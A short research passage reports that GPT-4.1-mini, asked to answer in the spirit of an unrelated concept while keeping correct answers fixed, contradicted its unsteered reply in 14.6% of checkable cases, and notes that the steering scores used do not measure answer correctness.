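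Steering a topic can change an answer that should stay the same. To make training examples for Mancelle-3B, Castillo and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer questions in the spirit of an unrelated concept, and explicitly told it not to change the correct answer when a question had only one. Among the 341,960 replies whose answers they could check, 14.6% contradicted the reply written without the concept. Two ordinary replies would sometimes disagree too, so the concept did not cause all of these contradictions. Still, a reply can express the requested concept fluently and give a different answer, and none of the scores used to compare these steering methods directly measures whether the answer is correct.
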